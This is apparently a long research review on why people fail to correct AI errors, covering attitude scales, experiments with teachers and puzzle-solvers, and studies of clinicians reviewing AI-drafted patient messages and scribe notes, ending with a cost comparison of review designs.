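In the emissions experiment, reviewers who thought well of AI accepted more wrong figures than sceptics did, although both groups had the same work to do. We can better judge whether attitude caused this difference if we know what the questionnaire asked and whether people in other experiments also correct less when they think well of AI.

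### What an attitude scale asks

Beck and colleagues used six questions from *Measuring public opinion towards artificial intelligence* (Novotny, Weber and colleagues, 2025). Novotny, Weber and colleagues designed the questions for surveys of the general public and tested them on 1,001 people in Germany and 3,091 in the United States. Two of the questions are about what people think of AI, two about what they feel and two about how they would behave, according to a summary of the same title by the company OwnYourAI. The score is the average of the six answers.

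Novotny and colleagues adapted the questions from a longer questionnaire. *ATTARI*, a collection of such questionnaires from the German university TU Chemnitz, gives the original wording, which includes "AI will make this world a better place" and "I have strong negative emotions about AI". The short version contains only statements that favour AI, so someone who tends to agree with whatever they read will get a high score. On the longer questionnaire, the same person would agree with both favourable and unfavourable statements and score near the middle. The enthusiasts in the emissions experiment may therefore have missed errors because they tend to agree with what they read.

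Researchers usually check a new scale by seeing whether it predicts people's other answers. In the German sample, the score accounted for 48% to 59% of the variation in how acceptable people found particular uses of AI, such as speech translation, legal document review and psychological counselling. *Can we assess attitudes toward AI with single items?* (2025) reports that all the attitude measures it compared were associated with trust in ChatGPT. These results only relate stated opinions to each other, so they don't show that people with high scores miss more errors.

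A single score can also conceal mixed feelings. Someone who both admires and fears AI may get the same middling score as someone who has hardly thought about it. Schepman and Rodway (2026), in *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, consider it important for a general scale to capture this ambivalence, and their ten-question version has separate subscales. *To trust or distrust AI* (2025) found that answers to a trust questionnaire fell into two groups, trust and distrust, rather than on a single scale, so a person could score high on both. OwnYourAI reports that Novotny and colleagues' score predicted acceptance less well among people whose thoughts and feelings about AI conflicted.

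In the German sample, people with favourable attitudes toward AI also tended to be younger and better educated, with more experience of AI and better digital skills. Some of these differences could produce a false link between attitude and missed errors, while others could hide a real one. Younger reviewers accepted more wrong emissions figures than middle-aged ones did, so a comparison that ignored age would make enthusiasm look more harmful than it is. Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, although only in three broad groups. Digital skills probably bias the comparison the other way. If people with better digital skills are also better at reading tables, enthusiasts should have had an advantage, which makes it harder to dismiss the finding that they missed more errors.

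A person's general attitude to AI may also be a poor predictor of how they treat an important output. In the German sample, people who were better educated or more familiar with AI were more favourable to AI in general, but more sceptical than others about high-risk uses.

### Trusting AI and following it

When Shaw and Nave gave reasoning puzzles to 1,372 participants, those with more trust in AI followed its wrong answers more often. Overall, participants accepted the AI's faulty reasoning 73% of the time and overruled it 20% of the time, according to Kyle Orland's Ars Technica article, *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. PsyPost reports that people with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were better at resisting the wrong answers.

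Ability could explain part of the link with trust. Unaided participants solved about 46% of the puzzles. Someone who can solve only 30% of them, and can't tell a good answer from a bad one, will do better by following any AI that is right more than 30% of the time. They have good reason to trust the AI and will also miss many of its errors, even if trust has no effect on how carefully they read. Diligence could also explain part of the link, if people who dislike thinking hard come to value a tool that does it for them.

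Knowledge of AI is another possible explanation. Beck and colleagues cite Horowitz and Kahn's (2024) study of national security decisions as finding that knowledge of AI and task difficulty influence whether people rely on a system too much or too little.

Psychologists studied liking for automation well before language models existed. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues asked people to screen X-ray images with advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Earlier work had linked trust and liking to reliance when there was only one adviser. In this study, the two advisers sometimes disagreed, and people often ignored both.

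Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues (2013), in *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why*, studied implicit attitudes, which are automatic associations that people may not be aware of. Psychologists often measure these by timing how quickly a person sorts words or pictures into categories. Merritt and colleagues concluded that people may be unable to say accurately why they trust a system as much as they do. If so, an opinion questionnaire would miss part of why someone accepts an output.

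A study of hiring suggests that stated opinions can be a poor guide to behaviour. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen applicants for 16 occupations. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four of the applicants were about equally qualified, two of them White and two from one other group (Asian, Black or Hispanic). The fifth was clearly unqualified.

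For high-status jobs, participants without AI advice picked more White applicants than others 49% of the time. The figure rose to 90% when a simulated AI recommended only the two White applicants, and fell to 9% when it recommended only the other two.

Even participants who later rated the recommendations as poor had followed them. Advice against the White applicants for high-status jobs made these participants about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly White applicants than they were without AI. Participants who thought the recommendations were good or important tended to shift further. Neither hiring experience nor familiarity with AI in hiring helped predict who followed the advice.

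The ratings are weak evidence that a good opinion causes deference, because people gave them after making their choices. Someone who has just followed a recommendation may call it good to justify following it. But the timing makes the result for the critics more striking, since they had every opportunity to notice that the advice was poor and say that they had ignored it.

Following the AI was also not clearly a mistake in any single scenario. With four equally qualified applicants and three places, a participant could reasonably use the recommendation to break a tie. The harm appears when many people do this with an AI that always favours the same group. Wilson and colleagues therefore show that people can follow advice they think little of, but not that they would accept an error they could see. Someone with a low opinion of the AI might follow it when applicants are equally qualified and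 still reject a wrong number in a table.

### What people do after seeing errors

People who already hold different opinions also differ in these other ways, which could affect any comparison between them. An experimenter can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to experiences that should change their opinion.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, did this with 577 US adults and an AI tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Each participant first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. For each diagram, participants guessed whether the tool would succeed, earning 10 cents if they were right. They then saw a summary of its record.

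In the second part, participants could pay to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. They stated the most they would pay, and the computer then picked a random price. If the price was no higher than their bid, they paid it and used the tool. This method gives people a reason to bid what using the tool is worth to them, because a lower bid can't reduce the price they pay and may make them miss a price they would have accepted.

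Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Both drops were statistically significant, but they were small compared with the change in the tool's record. If the tool worked as well for participants as it had in the demonstration, the chance to use it would be worth 45 cents after one error (0.9 × 50), 35 cents after three and 25 cents after five, a fall of 20 cents compared with 6 cents for the bids.

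One reading is that people had firm opinions already. Suppose a person bids 50 cents times the expected chance of success, and treats earlier opinion as equivalent to having seen n outputs. Four more successes out of ten then raise the bid by

50 × 4 / (n + 10) cents.

Setting this equal to 6 gives an n of about 23, so the ten diagrams counted for less than a third of the evidence. The calculation is rough, because participants had to write the instructions themselves and may have expected to do worse than in the demonstration. They may also have disliked the work or the risk, which would lower their bids whatever they thought of the AI.

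The result helps explain why the first three emissions figures made no difference to reviewers, who got no feedback on them. People seem to lower their expectations when they know a tool has failed, but only slowly.

Anthis and colleagues had also expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off AI more than errors on hard ones. The average bids for AI were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, participants' stated expectations of AI fell more after errors on easy diagrams.

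The study measured willingness to use a tool, which differs from willingness to correct its errors. Someone who has seen five failures might check each output more carefully, or might use the tool less often without checking its output any more closely. At work, where an employer may require everyone to use the tool, only more careful checking would reduce undercorrection.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that telling people an AI can make mistakes made them less likely to pick up its bias in a simulated medical task. The participants were not medical experts, and the effect of the warning did not depend on the type of error the AI made.

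Wilson and colleagues tried to change people's awareness of their own biases instead. Some participants took a test of their implicit associations between race and status before they screened résumés, and others took it afterwards. Taking it first seemed to increase choices that went against stereotypes by about 13%, but none of the separate comparisons was statistically significant. The increase was also in people's choices overall, so it doesn't show that they became better at resisting the AI.

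### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) varied only the supposed source of an error. They recruited 1,339 teachers in Greece, with an average of 20 years' experience, and showed each a student's exercise in their own subject with a grade of 5 out of 10. Half read that a colleague had given the grade, and the others read that an AI grading system had.

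The grade was always a 5, which was always wrong. A list beneath the exercise marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect. For some teachers, four answers were correct and the work deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh. For others, only one was correct and the work deserved a 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The teachers then entered the grade they thought the student should get.

In this design, effort is unlikely to explain a difference between the two labels. The list made the right grade easy to work out, and every teacher had to enter a grade, so changing the 5 took no more typing than repeating it. Any difference should come from what teachers believed or felt about the source.

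Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's grade was from the correct one. The table also gives that distance as a share of the original three-point error.

| Grade shown | Source named | Average distance from the right grade | Share of the three-point error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for work worth 8 (harsh) | Colleague | 1.38 | 46% |
| 5 for work worth 8 (harsh) | AI | 1.58 | 53% |
| 5 for work worth 2 (lenient) | Colleague | 1.93 | 64% |
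| 5 for work worth 2 (lenient) | AI | 1.81 | 60% |

After adjusting for teachers' characteristics, subject and location, the researchers found that the gap for harsh grades was 0.30 points larger with the AI label (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50), which gives their headline figure of 22%. Without the adjustment, the gap was 0.20 points, or 14%, larger. Both are fair estimates because the researchers assigned the labels at random, so it is safer to say that the AI label increased the gap by about 15% to 20%.

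For lenient grades, the label had no detectable effect. The adjusted difference was −0.11 points, with an interval from −0.63 to 0.41, which is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. Goulas and colleagues also analysed all the teachers together and found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient grades, which is better evidence that the direction of the error matters.

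A student who deserved an 8 would get roughly 6.6 on average if the harsh grade was labelled as a colleague's and 6.4 if it was labelled as an AI's. This difference is much smaller than the error that remained under both labels. Experienced teachers who could see the already marked answers left about half of the error uncorrected, even when they thought a colleague had made it. The lenient grades remained further from the right grade than the harsh ones under both labels.

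It isn't clear how much of this remaining error came from the suggested grade. No group graded the same exercise without seeing the 5, and some teachers may disagree that four correct answers out of five deserve an 8. The effect of the label remained when the researchers moved the right grade up or down by a point, so it doesn't depend on the exact grade the work deserved.

Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a summary from Megalokonomou's university, describes the AI label as making teachers less likely to correct the grade, but the averages don't establish that. A gap of 1.5 points could mean that half of the teachers accepted the error and left the grade at 5 while the other half raised it to 8, or that every teacher noticed the error but corrected it too little, raising the grade to 6.5.

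The experiment was also brief and hypothetical. Each teacher graded one exercise in a survey that took about seven minutes, and no student received the grade. Teachers may be more careful when a student can complain.

### Why the harsh grade survived

Goulas and colleagues attribute the result mainly to perceived competence. In the Monash summary, Megalokonomou says people see an AI's strictness as a sign of competence but don't judge it as generously when it is lenient.

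After grading, teachers rated the grader's ability, intent, fairness and responsibility, and how well they understood its reasoning, on a scale from −5 to +5. The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the label's effect passed through each rating. For harsh grades, the estimates were 73% for ability and 47% for responsibility. These add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap and the researchers tested each one separately.

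The reported results do not fit this explanation well. Teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both scenarios, although the difference was smaller for harsh grades. In this type of analysis, the effect through ability is a product:

(change in rated ability due to the AI label) × (change in the gap for each extra point of rated ability).

For harsh grades, the product was positive. If the AI label lowered the ability rating, the second term must be negative too, which would mean that teachers who thought the grader more able corrected more of the harsh grade, whereas deferring to competence would have led them to correct less. Goulas and colleagues interpret the positive product as a sign that the AI label raised perceived ability, which contradicts their comparison of the ratings.

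The order of the questions is also a problem, since a teacher who has just raised a grade from 5 to 8 may rate the grader badly because of that decision. The effect of the label stands because it doesn't depend on the ratings, but the reason for it is still unclear.

About three-quarters of the teachers who expressed reservations in written comments were concerned with ethics, mostly that an AI can't take account of a pupil's illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances. These teachers could still have expected an AI to add up marks correctly, which might explain why they left harsh grades unchanged, but then they should have left lenient grades unchanged too. Believing that an AI lacks compassion would also give them a reason to raise a harsh grade.

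Perhaps teachers explained a colleague's mistakes differently from the software's. They may have left a colleague's generous grade alone because they took it as kindness toward a pupil the colleague knew, a reason that would not apply to software. They may also have seen a harsh grade as a slip when it came from a colleague but as the result of a strict rule when it came from software. This explanation would fit the pattern, but the experiment did not test it.

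The difference between harsh and lenient errors may also be specific to grading. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants were equally willing to follow an AI whether it tended to produce false alarms or to miss cases. The researchers suggest that these participants, who were not doctors, may have considered the two errors equally important. Teachers have firm views about strictness and generosity, so whether an error is harsh or lenient probably matters more to them.

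### Do people who distrust AI catch more errors?

On average, the Greek teachers were neutral about whether AI can grade fairly (0.03 on the scale from −5 to +5) and leaned against letting it grade (−1.03) and against seeing this as ethically acceptable (−1.33). Yet they corrected less of a harsh grade when it came from an AI. Megalokonomou tells Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that distrust did not make teachers more vigilant and that "if anything, it went the other way".

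This seems to conflict with the emissions experiment, where sceptics caught more errors. But Beck and colleagues compared people with different attitudes who saw the same label, while Goulas and colleagues compared people with similar attitudes who saw different labels. Both results can be true, as this invented example for harsh grades shows:

| Teachers | Gap when a colleague gave the grade | Gap when an AI gave the grade |
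|---|---|---|
| Sceptical of AI (60% of teachers) | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| Favourable to AI (40% of teachers) | 1.40 | 1.80 |
| All teachers | 1.40 | 1.62 |

Most of these teachers are sceptical, and the AI label makes the average gap larger. The sceptics still correct more of the AI's error than the enthusiasts do. Evidence that distrust makes people less vigilant would have to include more distrustful teachers correcting less.

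Goulas and colleagues did not report that comparison, but they compared other groups of teachers. For harsh grades, the AI label increased the gap by 0.46 points among teachers younger than 51, by 0.44 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, and by 0.49 among those who rated their own technological skills highly. The effect was small and not significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree and those less confident with technology.

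The teachers who deferred most therefore resemble the people who tend to score high on Novotny and colleagues' attitude scale. This fits the finding that enthusiasts miss more errors, and goes against the idea that distrust leads to deference. The evidence is indirect, because the scale's results come from Germany and a young, confident teacher may still dislike AI. The differences between the groups are also uncertain, since Goulas and colleagues warn that some of the intervals overlap. They have published their data, so other researchers could compare teachers by attitude, although the teachers answered the attitude questions after grading.

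On average, the teachers leaned slightly towards distrusting AI, but their attitudes varied widely. The standard deviations were around 3 points on each question, so many teachers were favourable to AI grading and many were strongly against it. Almost half used AI tools at least weekly to prepare lessons.

Even a teacher who strongly opposes AI grading might think a particular AI grade is probably right. Average answers to the three questions differed, and teachers were less negative about whether AI can grade fairly than about whether it should grade at all. A general attitude score combines thoughts, feelings and intentions, so someone may score as a sceptic for reasons that have little to do with accuracy.

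The same distinction applies to Wilson and colleagues' participants, who followed advice they called poor. They may have thought the advice was bad in general but had no reason to reject it for a particular job.

People with favourable attitudes toward AI missed more errors in both the emissions task and Shaw and Nave's puzzles, but they may also have differed from the other participants in other ways. The randomised experiments show that a tool's record, a warning or a label can change behaviour, but each of these also changes what people expect of the output, so the experiments don't show that liking AI makes people miss errors. A better test would tell everyone the system's true error rate and then vary something that affects only how much people like it, such as a friendly or an irritating manner. If people still accepted more errors from the likeable version, expected accuracy could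 not easily explain the difference.

### What scepticism costs

Sceptics in the emissions experiment had an undercorrection rate about 7 percentage points lower than the enthusiasts', but an overcorrection rate about 3 points higher. Applied to 1,000 outputs, those differences have very different results depending on how many outputs are wrong:

| Wrong outputs in 1,000 | Extra errors that sceptics catch | Extra right outputs that sceptics reject |
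|---|---|---|
| 500 | 35 | 15 |
| 300 | 21 | 21 |
| 50 | 3.5 | 28.5 |

With 50 wrong outputs, sceptics reject about eight more right outputs for every extra error they catch. This may still be worthwhile if a missed error could injure a patient and a rejected output only needs a second look. The rates would probably differ on other tasks.

The teachers' experiment can't show this downside, because the suggested grade was always wrong and any large change in the right direction counted as an improvement. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) registers another experiment to test whether explanations and information about context help teachers tell good AI advice from bad.

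Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions in some cases and extra information about the patient in others. The patient information improved their performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, so they missed some of the potential benefit.

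Their second mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. Suppose a radiologist starts with no view either way, the scan suggests odds of 3 to 1 that the patient has a disease, and the AI gives the same odds. If the two judgements are independent, the combined odds are 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. But if the AI is only responding to the same shadow on the scan, the odds should stay at 3 to 1, or 75%. Encouraging these radiologists to trust the AI more might correct the first mistake but make the second worse, because they would become more certain whenever the AI agreed with them.

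## Professionals reviewing AI drafts at work

Most of the reviewers described so far were volunteers doing a short task for a small payment. Clinicians who review AI drafts know their subject, sign the result and can harm a patient by missing an error. They are also busy, and they review drafts day after day. Medicine is a good field for studying this kind of work because hospitals can often compare the AI's draft with the version the clinician signed.

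### Four faulty replies to patients

In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the serious errors in four of the drafts. One misspelt the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

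In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI drafts containing four errors. On average they missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one physician corrected all four. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited.

At least 65% of the physicians let an error through and at most 45% sent the draft untouched, so at least 20% edited a faulty draft and still left the error in. Since they were already changing the text, one more change would usually have taken little effort, so they more likely hadn't noticed the error. Correcting the misspelt medication would have taken seconds, which also suggests that physicians missed it, although some may have thought the patient would understand it anyway.

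The blood clot and the ketoacidosis were harder to catch because a physician had to read the patient's message and think of a diagnosis that the draft didn't mention, which is most of the work that the draft was supposed to save. Only five of the 20 physicians caught the ketoacidosis.

Biro and colleagues offer several explanations, including automation bias, fatigue and a loss of vigilance because most of the drafts were fine. Their study can't separate these explanations, because all the physicians reviewed the same drafts and nobody answered the messages without a draft. Some physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis even without a draft. The sample is also small. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 43% to 82%.

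After the task, 95% of the physicians said the drafts were helpful, 90% trusted them, 80% said they reduced mental workload and 75% thought they were safe to use. These ratings can't establish whether the physicians missed errors because they thought well of the AI, since only two of them didn't say they trusted the drafts, too few to compare with the rest. The ratings are a better reason to be cautious about surveys, because most of these physicians called the drafts safe after letting dangerous ones through.

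### How often AI-written notes are wrong

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on scribes, found that the documents treat the AI's text as provisional until a clinician has reviewed it. In one leaflet, Royal Devon in England promises patients that clinicians will "always review the notes".

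These reviewers have many errors to find. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three AI scribes in current use, found errors in about 25% of notes. That figure excludes invented identities and dates, because a real patient record would have supplied those details. Two AI models tried to refute each suspected error. Clinicians then checked samples of the errors the models could not refute and agreed with 32 out of 33.

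That agreement shows that the audit raised few false alarms, but not how many errors it missed. When the auditors changed only the instructions to the AI reviewer, the share of suspected errors it confirmed went from 9% to 79%. A scribe's error rate therefore means little unless we know how strict the review was.

Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, report an August 2025 survey of 1,003 UK general practitioners (GPs), of whom 141 used a scribe. Among these users, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of their notes, and 14% rated the errors they saw as significant to critical. When asked how often they corrected errors, 57% said often or almost always. When asked how much of the documentation they corrected, 41% said nearly all of it and 16% said a tenth or less.

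The 16% may have been correcting every error. A GP whose scribe makes a mistake in one note in ten needs to correct only one note in ten. But doctors can report only the errors they notice, so a GP who skims the drafts and misses most of the errors would report few errors and few corrections, just like a careful GP with an excellent scribe.

Blease and colleagues also point out that early users may be biased in favour of technology and judge the scribe generously. This could make the survey results look better even if it didn't affect how carefully users reviewed their notes. Most were pleased with the tool, since 80% said it reduced the time they spent on documentation.

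### What the editing logs show

Software logs can measure editing without relying on self-report. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describe a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. The vendor supplied editing figures for 960 of them. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians.

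The physicians also rated 356 drafts for errors, usually on the day of the visit. About a third had at least one problem. Omissions were the most common, in 18% of drafts, followed by invented information, in 11.5%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), the physician found an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it.

If two-thirds of drafts had no problem but only 15% went unedited, physicians must have edited many error-free drafts, so on the whole they weren't reluctant to change the text. But the unedited notes could still contain serious errors. If 5.3% of the 143 unedited notes did, that would be about eight notes. The true number would be lower if physicians read every draft and left only the good ones unedited, and higher if those who didn't edit hadn't read the drafts. Taylor and colleagues don't report whether the physicians corrected the errors they had rated, which would have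 been the most useful fact for judging undercorrection.

The percentage of words changed is a poor measure of how carefully someone has reviewed a note. One of the potentially serious errors was a statement that a patient had diabetes. In a 400-word note, correcting this by adding the word "not" would count as a 0.25% change. A physician who rewrote half of the note in their preferred style but left the diabetes error in would score 50%. A physician may also have read an unedited note closely and approved it.

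### Why clinicians change a draft

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, who used a scribe in their outpatient work. Accuracy was the least common of the four main reasons they gave for editing:

| Reason for editing | Clinicians who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Make the note more professional and quicker to read | 26 |
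| Add precision and detail that the specialty needs | 25 |
| Meet billing, coding and legal requirements | 25 |
| Correct factual, transcription and attribution errors | 17 |

The reasons overlap. For example, clinicians complained that the scribe turned "possibly this" into a definite diagnosis, which is both a factual error and a legal risk. Some of the plain errors were also alarming, such as a draft that recorded a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's own.

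Unlike paid volunteers, clinicians have billing and legal liability as reasons to correct a draft. Under the threshold rule, these reasons increase the gain from catching an error, so clinicians should put up with more work to correct it. They might also be more willing to correct errors that affect payment or liability than errors that only mislead the next doctor who reads the note. The interviews can't test this because they record the reasons people give for the changes they made, not the errors they left.

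*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026), by the same team, compared drafts with final notes, using 713 edited passages from 200 notes. Of these passages, 40% involved tests, procedures and orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medications and 26% diagnoses. Only 12% involved changes of terminology and 7% changes of tone or expressed certainty. Most of what clinicians changed was medical content, although they may talk a lot about professional style.

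This is good evidence that clinicians do more than improve the wording. But the sample included only notes that clinicians had edited, and the researchers compared the final versions with the drafts rather than with recordings of the visits. They could therefore count corrections but not the errors that remained.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* offers a rare comparison with unaided work, because its six physicians wrote discharge notes both with AI drafts and by hand. An audit of 50 drafts found one that described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians removed this error, and the least experienced one left it in. One error and six physicians are too few to show much about the effect of experience, but we would expect this result if recognising errors takes knowledge.

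The auditors also found six drafts that left something out. When the same physicians wrote up these cases by hand, they left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes, perhaps because they thought it unimportant. Reviewers would therefore sometimes have left an item out even without the AI, so counting every omission that survives review as undercorrection would exaggerate the harm done by the draft.

### The fall from 63.6% to 7.8%

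In *For the record*, a review of AI documentation in dentistry and other healthcare, O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) write that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

The figure comes from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*. They studied 217 notes that physicians dictated in 2016. Software turned the dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the physician reviewed and signed it. Zhou and colleagues made a careful transcript of each recording and compared every version with it. The percentages are the share of notes with at least one clinically significant error, meaning one that could plausibly affect the patient's future care.

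| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 138 (63.6%) | 468 | 8,161 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 | 461 |
| Signed by the physician | 17 (7.8%) | 21 | 328 |

Transcriptionists removed 91% of the clinically significant errors, and physicians then removed 20 of the remaining 41. If the physicians added no new errors, their undercorrection rate was about 51%.

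The physicians weren't necessarily worse at reviewing, because the transcriptionists had probably removed the obvious errors and left the difficult ones in text that looked clean. Only about one note in seven still had a clinically significant error, so physicians had little reason to expect one. The typical physician also signed the note almost a day after it came back and may have forgotten details of the dictation by then.

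In other ways the physicians had an easier job than the users of an ambient scribe. They had composed the notes themselves, so they could recognise a sentence they hadn't said. A scribe selects the content and wording, and its omissions may be especially hard to spot because, as O'Kane and colleagues point out, the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. The study is strong evidence that review by professional editors works, but much weaker evidence that a busy clinician reviewing an AI draft alone would achieve a similar reduction.

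### Writing it oneself

A clinician who gets a poor draft can also delete it and start again, which limits how far tedious corrections should lead people to accept errors. With the values used earlier for the threshold rule, a clinician who needs 8 units of effort to repair a draft should flag it only when the chance of an error exceeds 0.87. If writing a new reply takes only 4 units, the threshold drops to 0.60. Clinicians may therefore delete drafts that are very tedious to repair, losing the correct content as well as the errors.

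Discarding an AI draft and writing a new reply can save the effort of checking as well as correcting. The writer doesn't have to find every error in the draft, and someone who expects to write a new reply anyway doesn't have to check it at all. However, people also make mistakes in the replies they write themselves.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much work it would take to repair AI drafts of messages to patients. The researchers, at Dartmouth College, had AI models draft replies and compared each draft with a clinician's reply to the same message. The best commercial model's drafts contained 43% of the clinician's reply, and 20% of the draft could stay. To turn such a draft into the clinician's reply, someone would have to write more than half of the reply and delete four-fifths of the draft.

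Seegmiller and colleagues combined the two figures into a score and concluded that the best models would reduce editing by 25–26%. By the same score, using another clinician's reply as the draft would reduce editing by only 24%. Much of the estimated editing must therefore reflect differences in judgement and style between clinicians, so not all of it is error correction.

No clinician edited a draft in this study. A clinician who sees a reasonable draft may send it even though it differs from what they would have written, so clinicians could edit much less in practice. That saves work but can also let errors reach patients. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and was worried about constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medication, while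 the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

The draft's advice would have looked sensible to anyone who hadn't thought of pregnancy. The drafts often left out such questions. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special instructions or training did so in 2%.

Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the study, told Dartmouth that someone who has to edit 75% of a message may take longer than if they wrote it from scratch. He guesses that clinicians benefit substantially only when they edit less than 30%. By that standard, drafts that save only a quarter of the editing would offer little benefit. However, the study measured text rather than time, and Burdick also reports that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages.

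### Who uses the drafts

Clinicians seem to leave many drafts unused. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots made little use of AI-drafted replies, and almost all drafts needed editing before they could be sent. The drafts didn't consistently save time, although many clinicians felt they reduced the burden. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a New York University study in which using a draft saved about 20 seconds per reply, but the researchers thought reviewing and editing might offset the gains.

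Biro and colleagues asked physicians to work from the drafts, whereas a clinician with an ordinary inbox can ignore a draft and write a reply as usual. This difference may partly explain why so many physicians in the study sent faulty drafts unedited, even though live pilots found that nearly every draft needed changes.

In the trial in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, only nine of the 40 consultants and 11 of the 23 trainees with access used the scribe. Those who did added a median of 50 words to each note and deleted none, so they seem to have spent more effort filling gaps than removing false statements. They may also have left in unnecessary or wrong statements because nothing prompted them to delete any.

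Guo and colleagues' interviews suggest that clinicians often either edit drafts extensively or use the scribe only for the sections of the note that they consider reliable. Some also try to prevent errors during the visit, which moves some of the work from the review to the consultation. When a patient points to a rash, for example, the clinician says aloud that it is on the right arm so that the scribe will record it.

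*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analysed 428 comments from 279 physicians. Some called extensive editing a burden on their workload, while others said their notes needed little editing. The comments don't show whether physicians left errors uncorrected because of the effort involved.

AI drafts may also replace one kind of work with another. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports that emergency clinicians typed 722 fewer characters in each AI-assisted note. Yet among the 164 clinicians who wrote notes both with and without AI, the median active editing time was about the same, at 19.2 minutes with AI and 18.4 without. They may have used the time saved on typing to read and check the draft. Or, since nobody assigned them to use AI, they may have chosen it for longer or more complicated cases.

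Clinicians' freedom to choose whether to use AI scribes also makes it hard to learn from ordinary work how attitudes affect reviewing. In Blease and colleagues' survey, 46% of GPs neither used a scribe nor planned to. If sceptics tend to avoid the tools, most people reviewing AI drafts will already think well of them. None of these studies assigned clinicians to easier or harder forms of correction, or compared the errors left by enthusiasts with those left by sceptics. If a hospital made its scribe compulsory, sceptics would have to review drafts too, and they might catch more errors than the volunteers or just delete more text.

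## Tests of changes to the review process

A team that wants its reviewers to correct more errors can change the review work, who does it, or what reviewers think of the AI. Researchers have tested several of these changes in experiments. Some obvious ones remain untested, including the simplest way to spare reviewers the effort of correcting the errors they flag.

### Giving the repairs to someone else

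A team could adopt the split that Beck and colleagues proposed, with one group judging the figures and another correcting the flagged ones.

Beck and colleagues did not test this, and neither did any of the other experiments described so far. Their results suggest that it would produce more flags, both correct and incorrect.

Splitting the task also shifts the effort of correcting to the second person. Someone who receives a flagged 533 can search the table for a better number, but it is quicker to declare that 533 was right after all. The team could reduce this temptation by hiding the AI's figure and asking the second person to extract the value from scratch.

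Here is how the two designs might compare for a team reviewing 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong. The error rates and repair times are assumptions, and only the 48 seconds per judgement comes from the emissions experiment.

- **One person does both.** This person accepts 40% of the wrong outputs and rejects 4% of the right ones. Each repair takes another minute.
- **Two people split the task.** The judge accepts 34% of the wrong outputs and rejects 10% of the right ones. The second person spends two minutes on each flagged output, recognises 80% of the false flags, and wrongly clears 10% of the real errors.

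| Assumed rates, 1,000 outputs | One person judges and repairs | One judges, another repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the judge accepts | 20 | 17 |
| Errors the second person wrongly clears | – | 3 |
| **Errors missed in total** | **20** | **20** |
| Right outputs the judge flags | 38 | 95 |
| **False flags left at the end** | **38** | **19** |
| **Hours** | **14.5** | **17.6** |

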